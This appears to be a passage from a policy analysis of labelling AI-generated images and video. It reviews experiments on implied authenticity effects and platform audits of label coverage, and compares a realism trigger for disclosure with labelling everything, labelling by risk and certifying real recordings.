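| 90% | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 10% | 98 | 18 | 18% |

So a missing label is good evidence of authenticity when coverage is high. When coverage is low, it is nearly worthless as evidence, and it misleads anyone who thinks coverage is high. If a feed labels 10% of its AI images and a viewer assumes it labels 90%, the viewer will estimate a 2.4% chance that an unlabelled image is AI, when the chance is 18%. Viewers can't easily discover this mistake, because they can't see which labels are missing.

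Even a viewer who knows the true coverage can misjudge unlabelled images if the platform misses one kind of image more than others. Suppose a feed of 100 images has 20 made with AI, of which 15 are harmless pictures whose makers declare them and five are fake news photographs whose makers do not. Coverage is 75%, and only 5 of the 85 unlabelled images are AI-generated, about 6%. But if 20 of the real images are news photographs, then 5 of the feed's 25 news pictures are fake, or 20%, the same as without any labelling. The viewer therefore needs to know the coverage for the kind of picture they are looking at, and people who want to deceive are the least likely to declare their use of AI.

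### Fact-check warnings

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) models a reader who starts with some belief that a headline is true and a rough idea of how often fact-checkers check headlines and how often they get them wrong. Such a reader should believe a headline less if it carries a warning and more if it does not. The reader's estimates affect the size of both changes but not their direction, as long as the reader thinks that fact-checkers check some headlines and are right more often than wrong.

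In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true and half were invented. In one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 presidential election. The other group saw no warnings.

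In a study by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some headlines lowered belief in those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the others by 0.011. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. When the researchers asked some of the warned group what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline. About half gave the answer the researchers had in mind, that nobody had checked it yet.

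On average these readers were right to believe unmarked headlines a little more, because two-thirds of those headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The harm was that belief also rose in the six false headlines that had no warning.

Pennycook and colleagues concluded that warnings would raise average belief in false news if fact-checkers marked fewer than a third of the false headlines. Their own estimates put the threshold nearer a quarter, because the drop in belief for one marked headline offsets the rise for about three unmarked ones. Both figures assume that the rise for each unmarked headline stays the same size as fact-checkers mark fewer headlines. The researchers acknowledge that, under their model, this rise would shrink if people realised that fact-checkers review few headlines.

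### Tests on AI images

Wittenberg and colleagues suggested that AI labels might have a similar side effect, which they called the implied authenticity effect. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raises the same possibility under the name "implied un-manipulated effect". Unlike with headlines, viewers can inspect an AI image for flaws, so they may not need a label to doubt it.

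#### Twelve Instagram posts

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts in April 2025. Six used AI-generated or AI-altered images that the German news agency DPA had fact-checked, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. The other six used real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

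Participants rated whether the event in each post's image had actually taken place, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Without a label, real photographs averaged about 0.63 and AI images about 0.27, so people could tell them apart to some extent. The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label by 0.093. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 once people had seen a label (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031).

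The gain was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second figure is not significantly different from zero. The events in the real photographs took place, so a perfectly informed person would rate them 1. The rise from 0.63 to 0.65 is therefore an improvement, and it restores a little trust in genuine pictures, which is one of the things lawmakers hope labels will do. Any rise for the AI images is a harm, because the events in them did not take place and the same person would rate them 0.

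If the estimates are right, the labels did far more good than harm in this mix of posts. Summed across images, belief moved toward the correct answer by 0.42 for the labelled AI images and real photographs, and away from it by 0.03 for the three unlabelled AI images. Among the AI images alone, labels would lower average belief if more than about 11% of them were labelled, or about 17% if belief in the unlabelled ones rose by the full 0.019. As with the headlines, these thresholds assume that the rise would be the same whatever share was labelled, and Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only labelling half of the AI images.

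This study doesn't establish that labels help real photographs and leave unlabelled fakes alone. The difference between the two gains was not significant either, and the researchers say the study was too small to settle this. It used only six images of each kind. The researchers also counted an image as affected only if the person had already seen a label, so the affected ratings come later in the session on average. If people grow more trusting or more suspicious over the twelve posts, some of the 0.019 reflects that drift.

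The question is also ambiguous. It asks whether an event took place, and someone may know that an image is synthetic and still think it illustrates something real. A higher rating could therefore mean that the picture seemed more authentic or that the story seemed more likely. The average participant was also 31 and very used to the internet, and almost nobody was over 65. Older people are generally worse at spotting synthetic media, so they may depend more on labels.

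Participants also reacted much less than the Bayesian calculation would suggest. Half of the AI images carried labels, so a viewer who knew this should have halved the odds that any unlabelled image was AI. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, this would have raised the rating of a typical real photograph from 0.63 to about 0.77 and that of a typical unlabelled AI image from 0.27 to about 0.43. The actual gains were a small fraction of that, about what one would expect if viewers thought only 5% to 10% of AI images were labelled. Participants may have expected platforms to miss most AI images, or most of them may not have thought about missing labels.

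#### A larger study and a null result

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which a total of 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic and lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Seeing labels on only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. This matches the German result, and the sample was more than twelve times as large, so the implied authenticity effect is probably real. Its size matters more for policy, because a very large sample can detect an effect too small to worry about.

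The evidence on the other side comes from *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025), which also reports two experiments with political images. In the first, labels made people think humans had played a smaller part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change how true people thought the image was or whether they intended to engage with it. The second tested for spillover onto unlabelled synthetic images, and the total effect was close to zero.

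Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Seeing labelled images made people think an unlabelled one was more likely to be authentic, but it also made them more sceptical in general. Both effects are consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a viewer starts out believing that 10% of images in a feed are AI-generated, odds of 1 to 9. After seeing many labelled images, the viewer raises this estimate to 25%, odds of 1 to 3. If the viewer also thinks that labels catch two-thirds of AI images, the odds for an unlabelled one are a third of that, or 1 to 9 again. If the viewer thought labels caught a smaller share, unlabelled images would seem more suspicious than before labelling began.

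The combined size of the two effects is easier to establish than the size of either one, because researchers can randomise who sees labels but not how sceptical the labels make them. Still, the explanation fits evidence that general warnings that deepfakes exist make people doubt real recordings, since a feed full of AI labels is in a sense a constant warning.

The null result does not clearly contradict the others. Sanderson and colleagues measured the effect on unlabelled synthetic images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues also found a gain too small to distinguish from zero for those images. So there is less evidence that partial labelling increases trust in fakes that platforms miss, the harm its critics fear most, than there is for the implied authenticity effect in general. Studies might also disagree because the balance between reassurance and suspicion should depend on how many labels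 people see and how common they thought AI images were to begin with, as the invented numbers above illustrate. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people see labels every day for months and form a firm opinion of how much the platform catches.

### Marking the real items too

Readers can misunderstand a missing warning, because fact-checkers may have found the headline true or may never have checked it. Pennycook and colleagues reasoned that marking true headlines as well would remove the ambiguity, because any unmarked headline would then be unchecked.

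Their second study tested this on sharing instead of belief, with 1,568 Americans who shared political content on social media. The researchers told them that the website Snopes had fact-checked 75% of the headlines they would see, and explained what the marks meant. One group saw "FALSE" stamped in red across three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

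| | No marks | "FALSE" marks only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, marked | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, marked | | | 46.0% |
| True headline, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" marks were used, people became more willing to share unmarked headlines, especially false ones. Adding "TRUE" marks slightly reversed the effect. Participants' explanations fit the model. In the group with only "FALSE" marks, 38.3% thought that unmarked headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% in the group with both marks. In the "FALSE"-only group, this belief was reasonable, because it was correct for roughly 12 of the 20 unmarked headlines under the rules the researchers had explained.

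The remedy has a cost. True headlines that nobody had checked lost almost six points compared with no marking at all. The formula for AI labels shows when to expect this. If *v* is the share of real images that carry a "verified" mark, the odds that an unmarked image is AI become

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *v*) × odds that any image is AI.

When a platform marks the same share of real and AI images, a missing mark gives no information about whether an image is real. Suppose a feed has 20 AI images out of 100, and the platform labels half of the AI images. If it also verifies half of the 80 real ones, 10 of the 50 unmarked images are AI-generated, which is the original 20%. If it verifies only a tenth of the real ones, 12% of the unmarked images are AI-generated, almost the same as with no verification. If it verifies four-fifths, the figure is 38%, and people have good reason to be suspicious of unmarked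 images. That suspicion would harm people who have genuine footage but no way to prove it, such as a bystander whose old phone does not sign its recordings.

A mark such as "Made by a human" would certify only how a picture was made, whereas "TRUE" on a headline is a verdict on the claim. The 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein that circulated as a picture of Maduro would qualify as "Made by a human". If people already treat a missing AI label as a mild sign that a claim is true, they would probably treat an explicit mark of authenticity as a stronger one. A platform that introduced such marks would need to word them carefully, perhaps by giving the date and place of the recording, which would have exposed the false claim about the Hussein photograph.

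Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "Human-made" or "Verified" labels on images. Mitrevska and colleagues used a "Made by a human" label and recommend considering such labels alongside AI ones, but their laboratory study measured brain activity and eye movements, not trust in unlabelled pictures. The study still bears on how accurate such labels would need to be, because the brain responses of its thirty participants did not clearly distinguish AI faces from real ones. This suggests that viewers would have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. A fake labelled "Made by a human" would be in a better position than one with no label.

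### The liar's dividend

People in power can exploit the existence of fakes by dismissing a genuine recording as one. The advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) describes two ways it could work. A politician who calls a true story fake may leave the public unsure what to believe, or may rally core supporters against the people spreading it.

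In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned of a politician's scandal and then of the politician's response. Both kinds of false denial tested raised support for the politician, including among people of different party loyalties, and denial worked better than apologising or staying silent. Denials worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video of it. General trust in the media did not fall. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain in support.

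The result for video is reassuring, but it may not last. Schiff and colleagues posted these findings by 2023, before the current video generators, when most people had little reason to doubt a clear video of a politician speaking. In more recent tests, viewers looking for fakes have also rejected many genuine clips. A politician's denial that a video is real is more plausible today than it was a few years ago, and the Bayesian reader in these calculations would give it more weight.

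Schiff and colleagues studied denials, not AI labels, so whether labels help or hurt has to be inferred from the other experiments. Labels should help to the extent that people take a missing label as evidence that a recording is real. If a platform reliably labels political deepfakes, voters can ask why it did not label the recording that a politician calls fake. The gain of 0.024 for real photographs suggests that labels have a small effect of this kind. The effect also depends on how well labels cover the kind of fake the politician alleges. As long as platforms depend heavily on declarations, a politician can reasonably answer that whoever faked the video would not have declared it.

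Labels can also do harm in two ways. They can create the general scepticism that Sanderson and colleagues found, which makes any denial easier to believe. A wrong label on a genuine recording can also seem to give independent support to a politician who denies it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a false deepfake warning made people much less likely to rely on a real confession, even though the official had not denied it. An "AI-generated" label on authentic video that a newsroom had only sharpened with AI could do similar damage.

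The two errors a platform can make therefore do different amounts of harm. A missed fake gains perhaps a hundredth of a point on the German scale from the labels around it. A mislabelled real recording can lose much of its value as evidence, and the person it incriminates has a strong reason to draw attention to the label. A platform that wants to protect real recordings should accept lower coverage before it accepts many false labels, at least for footage of public figures. It also needs a quick way to correct wrong labels. When a public figure disputes a particular recording, the evidence supports fact-checking that recording more than any general labelling scheme, because fact-checking eliminated the dividend in the experiments.

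## Whether a realism trigger protects what people believe

A disclosure rule can change what people believe only through labels they see. Even a well-chosen realism trigger achieves little if most of the content that meets it has no label, so the first question is how much of that content gets labeled in practice.

### How much synthetic media carries a label

In 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks to see whether the platforms would label them. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

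Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. These were easy cases, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks.

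Files lose their marks at several points on the way to the viewer. The generator has to write the metadata, the file has to keep it until upload, the platform has to read it, and the platform has to show a notice where people will look. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of files would end up with a visible label.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that it carried a signed C2PA record of its origin, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record from the published clip. Only YouTube added a notice, which said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the record nor the visible watermark.

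Platforms have since become better at reading these records. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that in Indicator's March 2026 test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But if a platform strips the record from the published copy after reading it at upload, anyone who downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere shares a file without the record.

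#### Coverage in ordinary feeds

Audits of other people's posts also count the labels that uploaders add themselves. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI-generated content, often with automated tools. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, these accounts posted 43,798 AI items, 55% of which had no label. Creators added nearly all the labels, and TikTok's own label appeared on only 1.38% of posts. One creator in ten labelled consistently, and three in ten never did. Accounts that post AI content openly are probably more willing to declare it than people who want a fake to pass as real, so the 45% labelling rate probably overstates coverage of deceptive posts.

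Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) provides the best estimate of how often misleading posts with AI-generated images or video are labeled. In October 2025, researchers collected posts on health, war, climate, migration and politics from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They sampled these at random, giving posts with more views a greater chance of selection so that the sample reflected what people saw. Professional fact-checkers then identified the misleading posts. Of those that contained AI-generated images or video, only 16.5% carried a visible label.

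Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and describes them as rates within each platform. That can't be right, because the overall rate of 16.5% can't be higher than the rate on every platform. The three figures add up to about 16.5%, so they are probably shares of the total. In that case, based on how much AI-made misinformation the fact-checkers found on each platform, about a quarter of it had a label on TikTok, compared with about 4% on YouTube.

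The only audit of posts collected after the EU's duty began covers advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scan by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. In September 2026 the company checked 37,768 pictures and videos that advertisers had used on Facebook and Instagram, and its detector judged 3,379 of them to be AI-generated or manipulated. The accompanying text mentioned AI for two of the flagged files. None of the 971 files checked for provenance metadata had any.

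This is weak evidence about compliance. The company has an interest in finding undisclosed fakes, and its detector will have flagged some real pictures. The count covers only the advertisement's text, so it could miss a notice inside the picture or one that Meta added. The company also could not tell where most of the advertisements ran, so it is unclear which ones EU law covered. Still, with only two disclosures found, these errors would have to be enormous for compliance to have been good.

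#### What the EU's duty leaves out

The EU's duty will not close this gap by itself, because it does not bind private users or platforms that only host other people's posts. People who intend to deceive will ignore it, and authorities can fine only those they can identify. Technical gaps and a lack of common standards could also undermine enforcement against those it does bind, according to experts cited in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026).

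Private use is also hard to tell from professional use from outside, because the difference depends largely on whether someone regularly earns money from the activity. Of the 354 accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed, 129 had enough followers for TikTok's payment programme, but only 13% of their posts met its other conditions. Some accounts earned money by promoting products instead. An authority would need an account's financial records to know whether its owner had a duty to label.

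Machine-readable marks are a partial remedy for private fakes. According to the European Commission, a company that supplies an AI system must put them in the output even when the user is a private person making a Christmas card. A platform that kept and read the marks could label the card, or a fake news photograph made with the same tool. But the Commission only encourages platforms to do this, and in early 2026 Science Feedback found no provision that explicitly required them to label AI content systematically.

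### How much coverage is enough

Low coverage can do harm as well as little good, because labels on some AI images can make people trust the unlabelled ones more. Let *k* be coverage, *d* the drop in perceived authenticity when an AI image has a label, and *s* the rise for an AI image without one. Averaged over all AI images, perceived authenticity falls by

*kd* − (1 − *k*)*s*.

This is positive, meaning that people become less likely on average to take AI images for real, when

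*k* > *s* / (*d* + *s*).

Pawelczyk and colleagues estimate a *d* of 0.091 for the "AI-generated" label and an *s* of 0.019 across all unlabelled images, which gives a break-even coverage of 0.019/0.110, or about 17%. Using their *s* of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images alone gives about 11%. The table applies the formula to the audits.

| Coverage | Where auditors found it | Net fall if *s* = 0.019 | Net fall if *s* = 0.011 |
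|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Instagram, March 2026 test | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| 16.5% | AI-made misinformation on six platforms | −0.001 | 0.006 |
| 33% | Five platforms, 2025 test | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 45% | TikTok accounts devoted to AI content | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 67% | LinkedIn and Pinterest, March 2026 test | 0.055 | 0.057 |

Labels on AI-made misinformation were therefore at about the break-even point in October 2025. That threshold is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for *s* alone, 0.006 to 0.031, allows a break-even coverage anywhere from 6% to 25%. The table's more robust result is that labels hardly change the average in either direction at low coverage. The largest low-coverage shift in the table, 0.006, is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation of people's ratings, too small to matter much.

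The calculation also assumes that *s*, which Pawelczyk and colleagues measured with labels on half the AI images, stays the same at every level of coverage. It probably does not, since a missing label means less when labels are rare. Suppose *s* is proportional to coverage, so that it is 0.019 at 50% and 2*k* × 0.019 in general. The net fall becomes

*k* × [0.091 − 0.038(1 − *k*)].

The bracket is never less than 0.053, so labels lower the perceived authenticity of AI images at any coverage, with no threshold. A threshold would exist only if people kept trusting unlabelled images when labels were rare. They might do so if platforms promote their labelling more than their coverage justifies, so a platform with poor coverage shouldn't encourage people to rely on its labels.

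#### Averages and deceivers

An average over all AI images can hide a bad result for the deceptive ones, which matter most. Suppose a feed has 100 AI images. Eighty are harmless, and 60% of those carry labels because their makers declare them. Twenty are meant to deceive, and 5% of those carry labels. Coverage is 49%, and with *s* at 0.019, average perceived authenticity falls by 0.035, but it rises by about 0.014 for the twenty deceptive images.

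That rise is small and must be weighed against a gain the formula leaves out. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that labels raised the perceived authenticity of real photographs by 0.024. In a feed with four real photographs for every AI image, that is 0.096 per AI image, slightly more than the benefit of labelling every AI image. If the estimate holds outside the experiment, people would judge a typical feed more accurately with labels than without, even at low coverage. The gain would shrink if platforms put AI labels on many real photographs.

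So platforms have no good reason to withhold labels until coverage passes 17%. Concentrating on coverage of deceptive content is much easier to justify, since a platform can reach high average coverage by labelling content from people who would have declared their AI use anyway.

These sums concern only whether a pictured event seems to have happened. The evidence is less favourable to labels on whether people end up believing more true claims and fewer false ones.

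### What a realism trigger gets right

A label is most useful when viewers would otherwise be wrong, and a realism trigger targets those cases. People catch only about half of the newest video fakes even when they are looking for them, but they don't need a label to know that a cartoon is not a recording. A redundant label may have no effect, as in the experiment on the EU's chatbot label, where almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI.

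One video in Science Feedback's sample featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas, who claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no label. Its channel posted only videos of this invented doctor and earned money from them. The claim's credibility depends almost entirely on her looking like a real doctor, so viewers who learned that she did not exist would have good reason to discount it. The EU's rule would require a label on a video like this if its maker published it for a European audience today, because she could plausibly exist and the activity is professional.

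Exempting unrealistic content from labelling also does little to weaken a missing label as evidence that a picture is real. If a platform labels every realistic AI picture and no cartoons, an unlabelled picture is either a real recording or something that no one would mistake for one.

The trigger's third advantage, fewer labels, is smaller than it sounds. AI Forensics, the group that published the TikTok report, found in an earlier search of TikTok and Instagram that more than 80% of AI content was photorealistic. If so, exempting the rest would remove less than a fifth of the labels. In Resemble AI's scan of advertisements, 70% of the flagged items it classified were built to pass as a real photograph or video, and a separate category imitated customers' phone footage, so a trigger would exempt less than 30%. It is plausible that people stop noticing labels they see too often, but the experiments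 on AI labels have not followed people long enough to test this.

### Objections to the trigger

#### Real footage with a false caption

A realism trigger does not apply to false claims attached to real footage. During the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, people shared real CNBC video with the claim that it showed someone in Muslim attire walking in the burning cathedral. The journalism institute Poynter (2019) reports that the person was a firefighter. That video would not get an AI label under any of the rules.

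In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, correct AI labels lowered belief in false claims beside AI images by about four points and raised belief in false claims beside human-made images by about as much. So even if checking captions is a job for fact-checkers, a labeling rule can affect whether people believe false captions on real pictures.

If those effects held in a real feed, labels would lower total belief in falsehoods only where more than half of the false claims came with AI images. In Science Feedback's sample, the share was 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. On TikTok, perfect labelling would lower belief by four points for about a quarter of the false claims and raise it by four points for the rest, so average belief in false claims would rise by about two points.

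The real effect is probably less bad than that. Half of all posts in the experiment carried labels, and labels should do less to make unlabelled posts believable where they are scarcer. Even if this effect were half as strong, though, labels would lower total false belief only where AI images accompanied at least a third of false claims. The true shares of false claims with AI images or video are higher than reported, because fact-checkers counted only those they could recognise by eye. Many of the other posts on X and Facebook were text without pictures, so a missing label would not reassure readers about them. The four-point estimates could also be off by a point or two. A well-enforced realism trigger could therefore reduce belief in falsehoods overall or slightly increase it.

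The objection is therefore a good reason to pair AI labels with fact-checks, but it is a weak argument against the realism trigger in particular, since a rule that labelled all AI content would have the same problem.

#### Harmless pictures lose credibility

A realism trigger puts the same label on a travel company's realistic AI picture of a surfer, a newspaper's realistic AI illustration of a true story, and a fake picture of an arrest that never happened. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels lowered belief in true claims with AI images by about eight points, twice as much as they lowered belief in false ones.

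Some of that loss is justified. Someone who believed a story because a photograph seemed to document it should be less sure once the photograph turns out to be synthetic, until another source confirms the story. But the claim is still true, so a label that leads people to reject it leaves them worse informed. Publishers can avoid the problem by using a real photograph or saying what AI did, for example that it produced the background. The experiments with headlines suggest that readers doubt content less when a label describes a limited role for AI, though researchers have not yet established this for pictures.

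How much the objection matters depends on how many realistic AI images accompany true claims. Science Feedback looked for AI only in posts that fact-checkers had already judged misleading, so its data can't be used to estimate that number. If most realistic AI images are harmless, labeling all of them will lead people to doubt true claims more often than it keeps them from believing false ones. A trigger based on realism alone cannot adjust for this. The Commission adjusts for it a little by exempting changes unlikely to mislead anyone about what matters, such as an invented road behind a real car.

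#### The maker has to guess

A realism trigger requires the person who made the content to predict how it will look to others. That person is badly placed to do so because they know it is synthetic and may have spent a long time looking at its flaws. The Commission makes the prediction harder by including the viewers who are most easily misled.

A company can test an item by mixing it with real recordings, showing them all to 100 people from its expected audience, and counting how many take the item for a real recording. If 20 do, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is small enough to tell a convincing fake from an obvious one. A broadcaster or political campaign can afford this for an important video. A small shop owner can't test every picture, but can follow the Commission's examples and add a label when in doubt.

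An unnecessary label on an AI picture is still accurate, though it may reduce the maker's credibility somewhat. A missing label can bring a heavy fine, so careful companies will label nearly every AI picture that looks photographic. This removes much of the guesswork about which pictures need labels, but also much of the selectivity that was supposed to justify the realism trigger.

#### Better fakes bring more content under the rule

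As generators improve, more of their output will pass for real, so a trigger based on what fools people will cover more of it. If generators became good enough, every AI picture in a photographic style that shows something possible would need a label. The rule would then sort content by style and subject rather than by how convincing it is.

This would make the rule easier to apply, since it is simpler to judge whether a picture looks like a photograph of something possible than whether an elderly viewer would notice the hands. It would still exempt cartoons, dragons and the sphinx over the Eiffel Tower. But it would also put labels on more harmless pictures, so the trigger would have to rely more on exemptions like the one for product backgrounds.

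The EU's test for whether synthetic media needs a label depends partly on what the audience expects. If people come to assume that any striking picture may be AI-generated, a company could argue that its realistic fake needs no label because nobody would believe it. The labeling duty would then weaken just as people stopped trusting real recordings. Regulators can prevent this by basing the test on what a viewer who took the picture at face value would conclude, and the Commission's emphasis on the most easily misled viewers partly does this.

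### Alternatives

Legislators could instead require labels on all AI content, require them based on the harm the content might do, or have authentic recordings certified. The table compares how each option would handle the problems with a realism trigger.

| | Realism trigger | Label all AI content | Label by risk of harm | Certify real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to decide | Whether an audience could take it for real | Whether AI made it | Whether it is false or dangerous | Whether the recording is genuine |
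| People who want to deceive | Will not declare it | Will not declare it | Others can label their posts | Cannot easily get the mark |
| True claims with AI pictures | Lose some belief | Lose some belief | Unaffected if the judgement is right | Get no mark |
| Real footage, false caption | Missed | Missed | Caught if someone checks it | Certified as genuine |
| Main weakness | Predicting what people believe | More labels that tell people nothing | Slow and open to dispute | Doubt about unmarked recordings |

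#### Labelling everything

China requires labels on all AI-generated content, so makers do not have to predict whether people will mistake it for real. For pictures that look like photographs, this rule should affect belief in the same way as a well-applied realism trigger, because the same pictures would carry labels. People who want to deceive would ignore it as readily as they would a realism trigger.

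China's rules are likely to raise coverage mainly because they require platforms to check for marks and penalise people who remove labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the rules also penalise people who label human-made content as AI-generated, which gives real recordings some protection. Legislators could add all of these provisions to a rule with a realism trigger.

#### Labelling by risk of harm

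A rule could require labels only on content about sensitive subjects, or only on content that someone has judged misleading. Choosing by subject is simpler, but a rule limited to obvious choices like elections and war would have missed most of the AI-made misinformation in Science Feedback's sample. Health accounted for 57% of it on TikTok and 61% on YouTube.

Judging individual posts addresses false claims directly. It would flag the Notre-Dame video but not a newspaper's harmless AI illustration. This selectivity is its main advantage, because a "Misleading" label may be no stronger than an "AI-generated" one. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the two labels lowered perceived authenticity by almost exactly the same amount.

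The 354 TikTok accounts together posted about 1,400 AI items a day, more than any team of fact-checkers could investigate. Fact-checkers can start with the most-viewed posts, but many people will have seen a false post before its warning appears. Warnings on some posts can also make people believe the unmarked ones more, so fact-checking has a coverage problem too. It works better as an addition to origin labels, applied to a small number of influential posts, than as a replacement for them.

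#### Certifying real recordings

Certification relies on people who make genuine recordings, such as news photographers, who want others to know that their work is real. A camera can sign the file when it takes the picture, and a forger cannot easily copy the signature. An AI label instead depends on the maker of a fake to declare it, and that person may have every reason to keep quiet.

Signing recordings to show they are real requires platforms to preserve the signature, and all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed such records. It would also take years for most cameras and phones to sign what they record. Until then, a missing certificate would be almost no evidence that a recording was fake, and once certificates became common, it would count against bystanders with older phones. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labelling at the Open University, told The Washington Post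 that the worst outcome would be a world in which every photograph "has to be mistrusted until it can be positively authenticated".

Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that marking content as genuine can also give people false confidence in it. The Notre-Dame video would have qualified for a certificate, which would probably have made the false caption more convincing. Including the date and place on the certificate would help expose old footage, but it would not have shown that the figure was a firefighter.

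The public tools for checking AI marks are not good enough to fill these gaps either. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

#### Which rule to choose

A realism trigger is a reasonable choice among rules that depend on makers to disclose. It puts labels on nearly all the content that could pass for a recording and exempts content that could not. A duty to label everything would be simpler but would do little more to protect what people believe. Requiring platforms to keep marks, read them and show labels on the item itself would help more, because it would cover content from private users and careless companies whether or not they declared anything.

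None of this would stop false claims from spreading with real pictures, or with fakes from generators that add no marks. For those, a platform would still need fact-checks on the posts that reach the most people. Certificates would help most with recordings that someone is likely to dispute and that the publisher can sign from the start, such as news footage of a war or a politician's speech.
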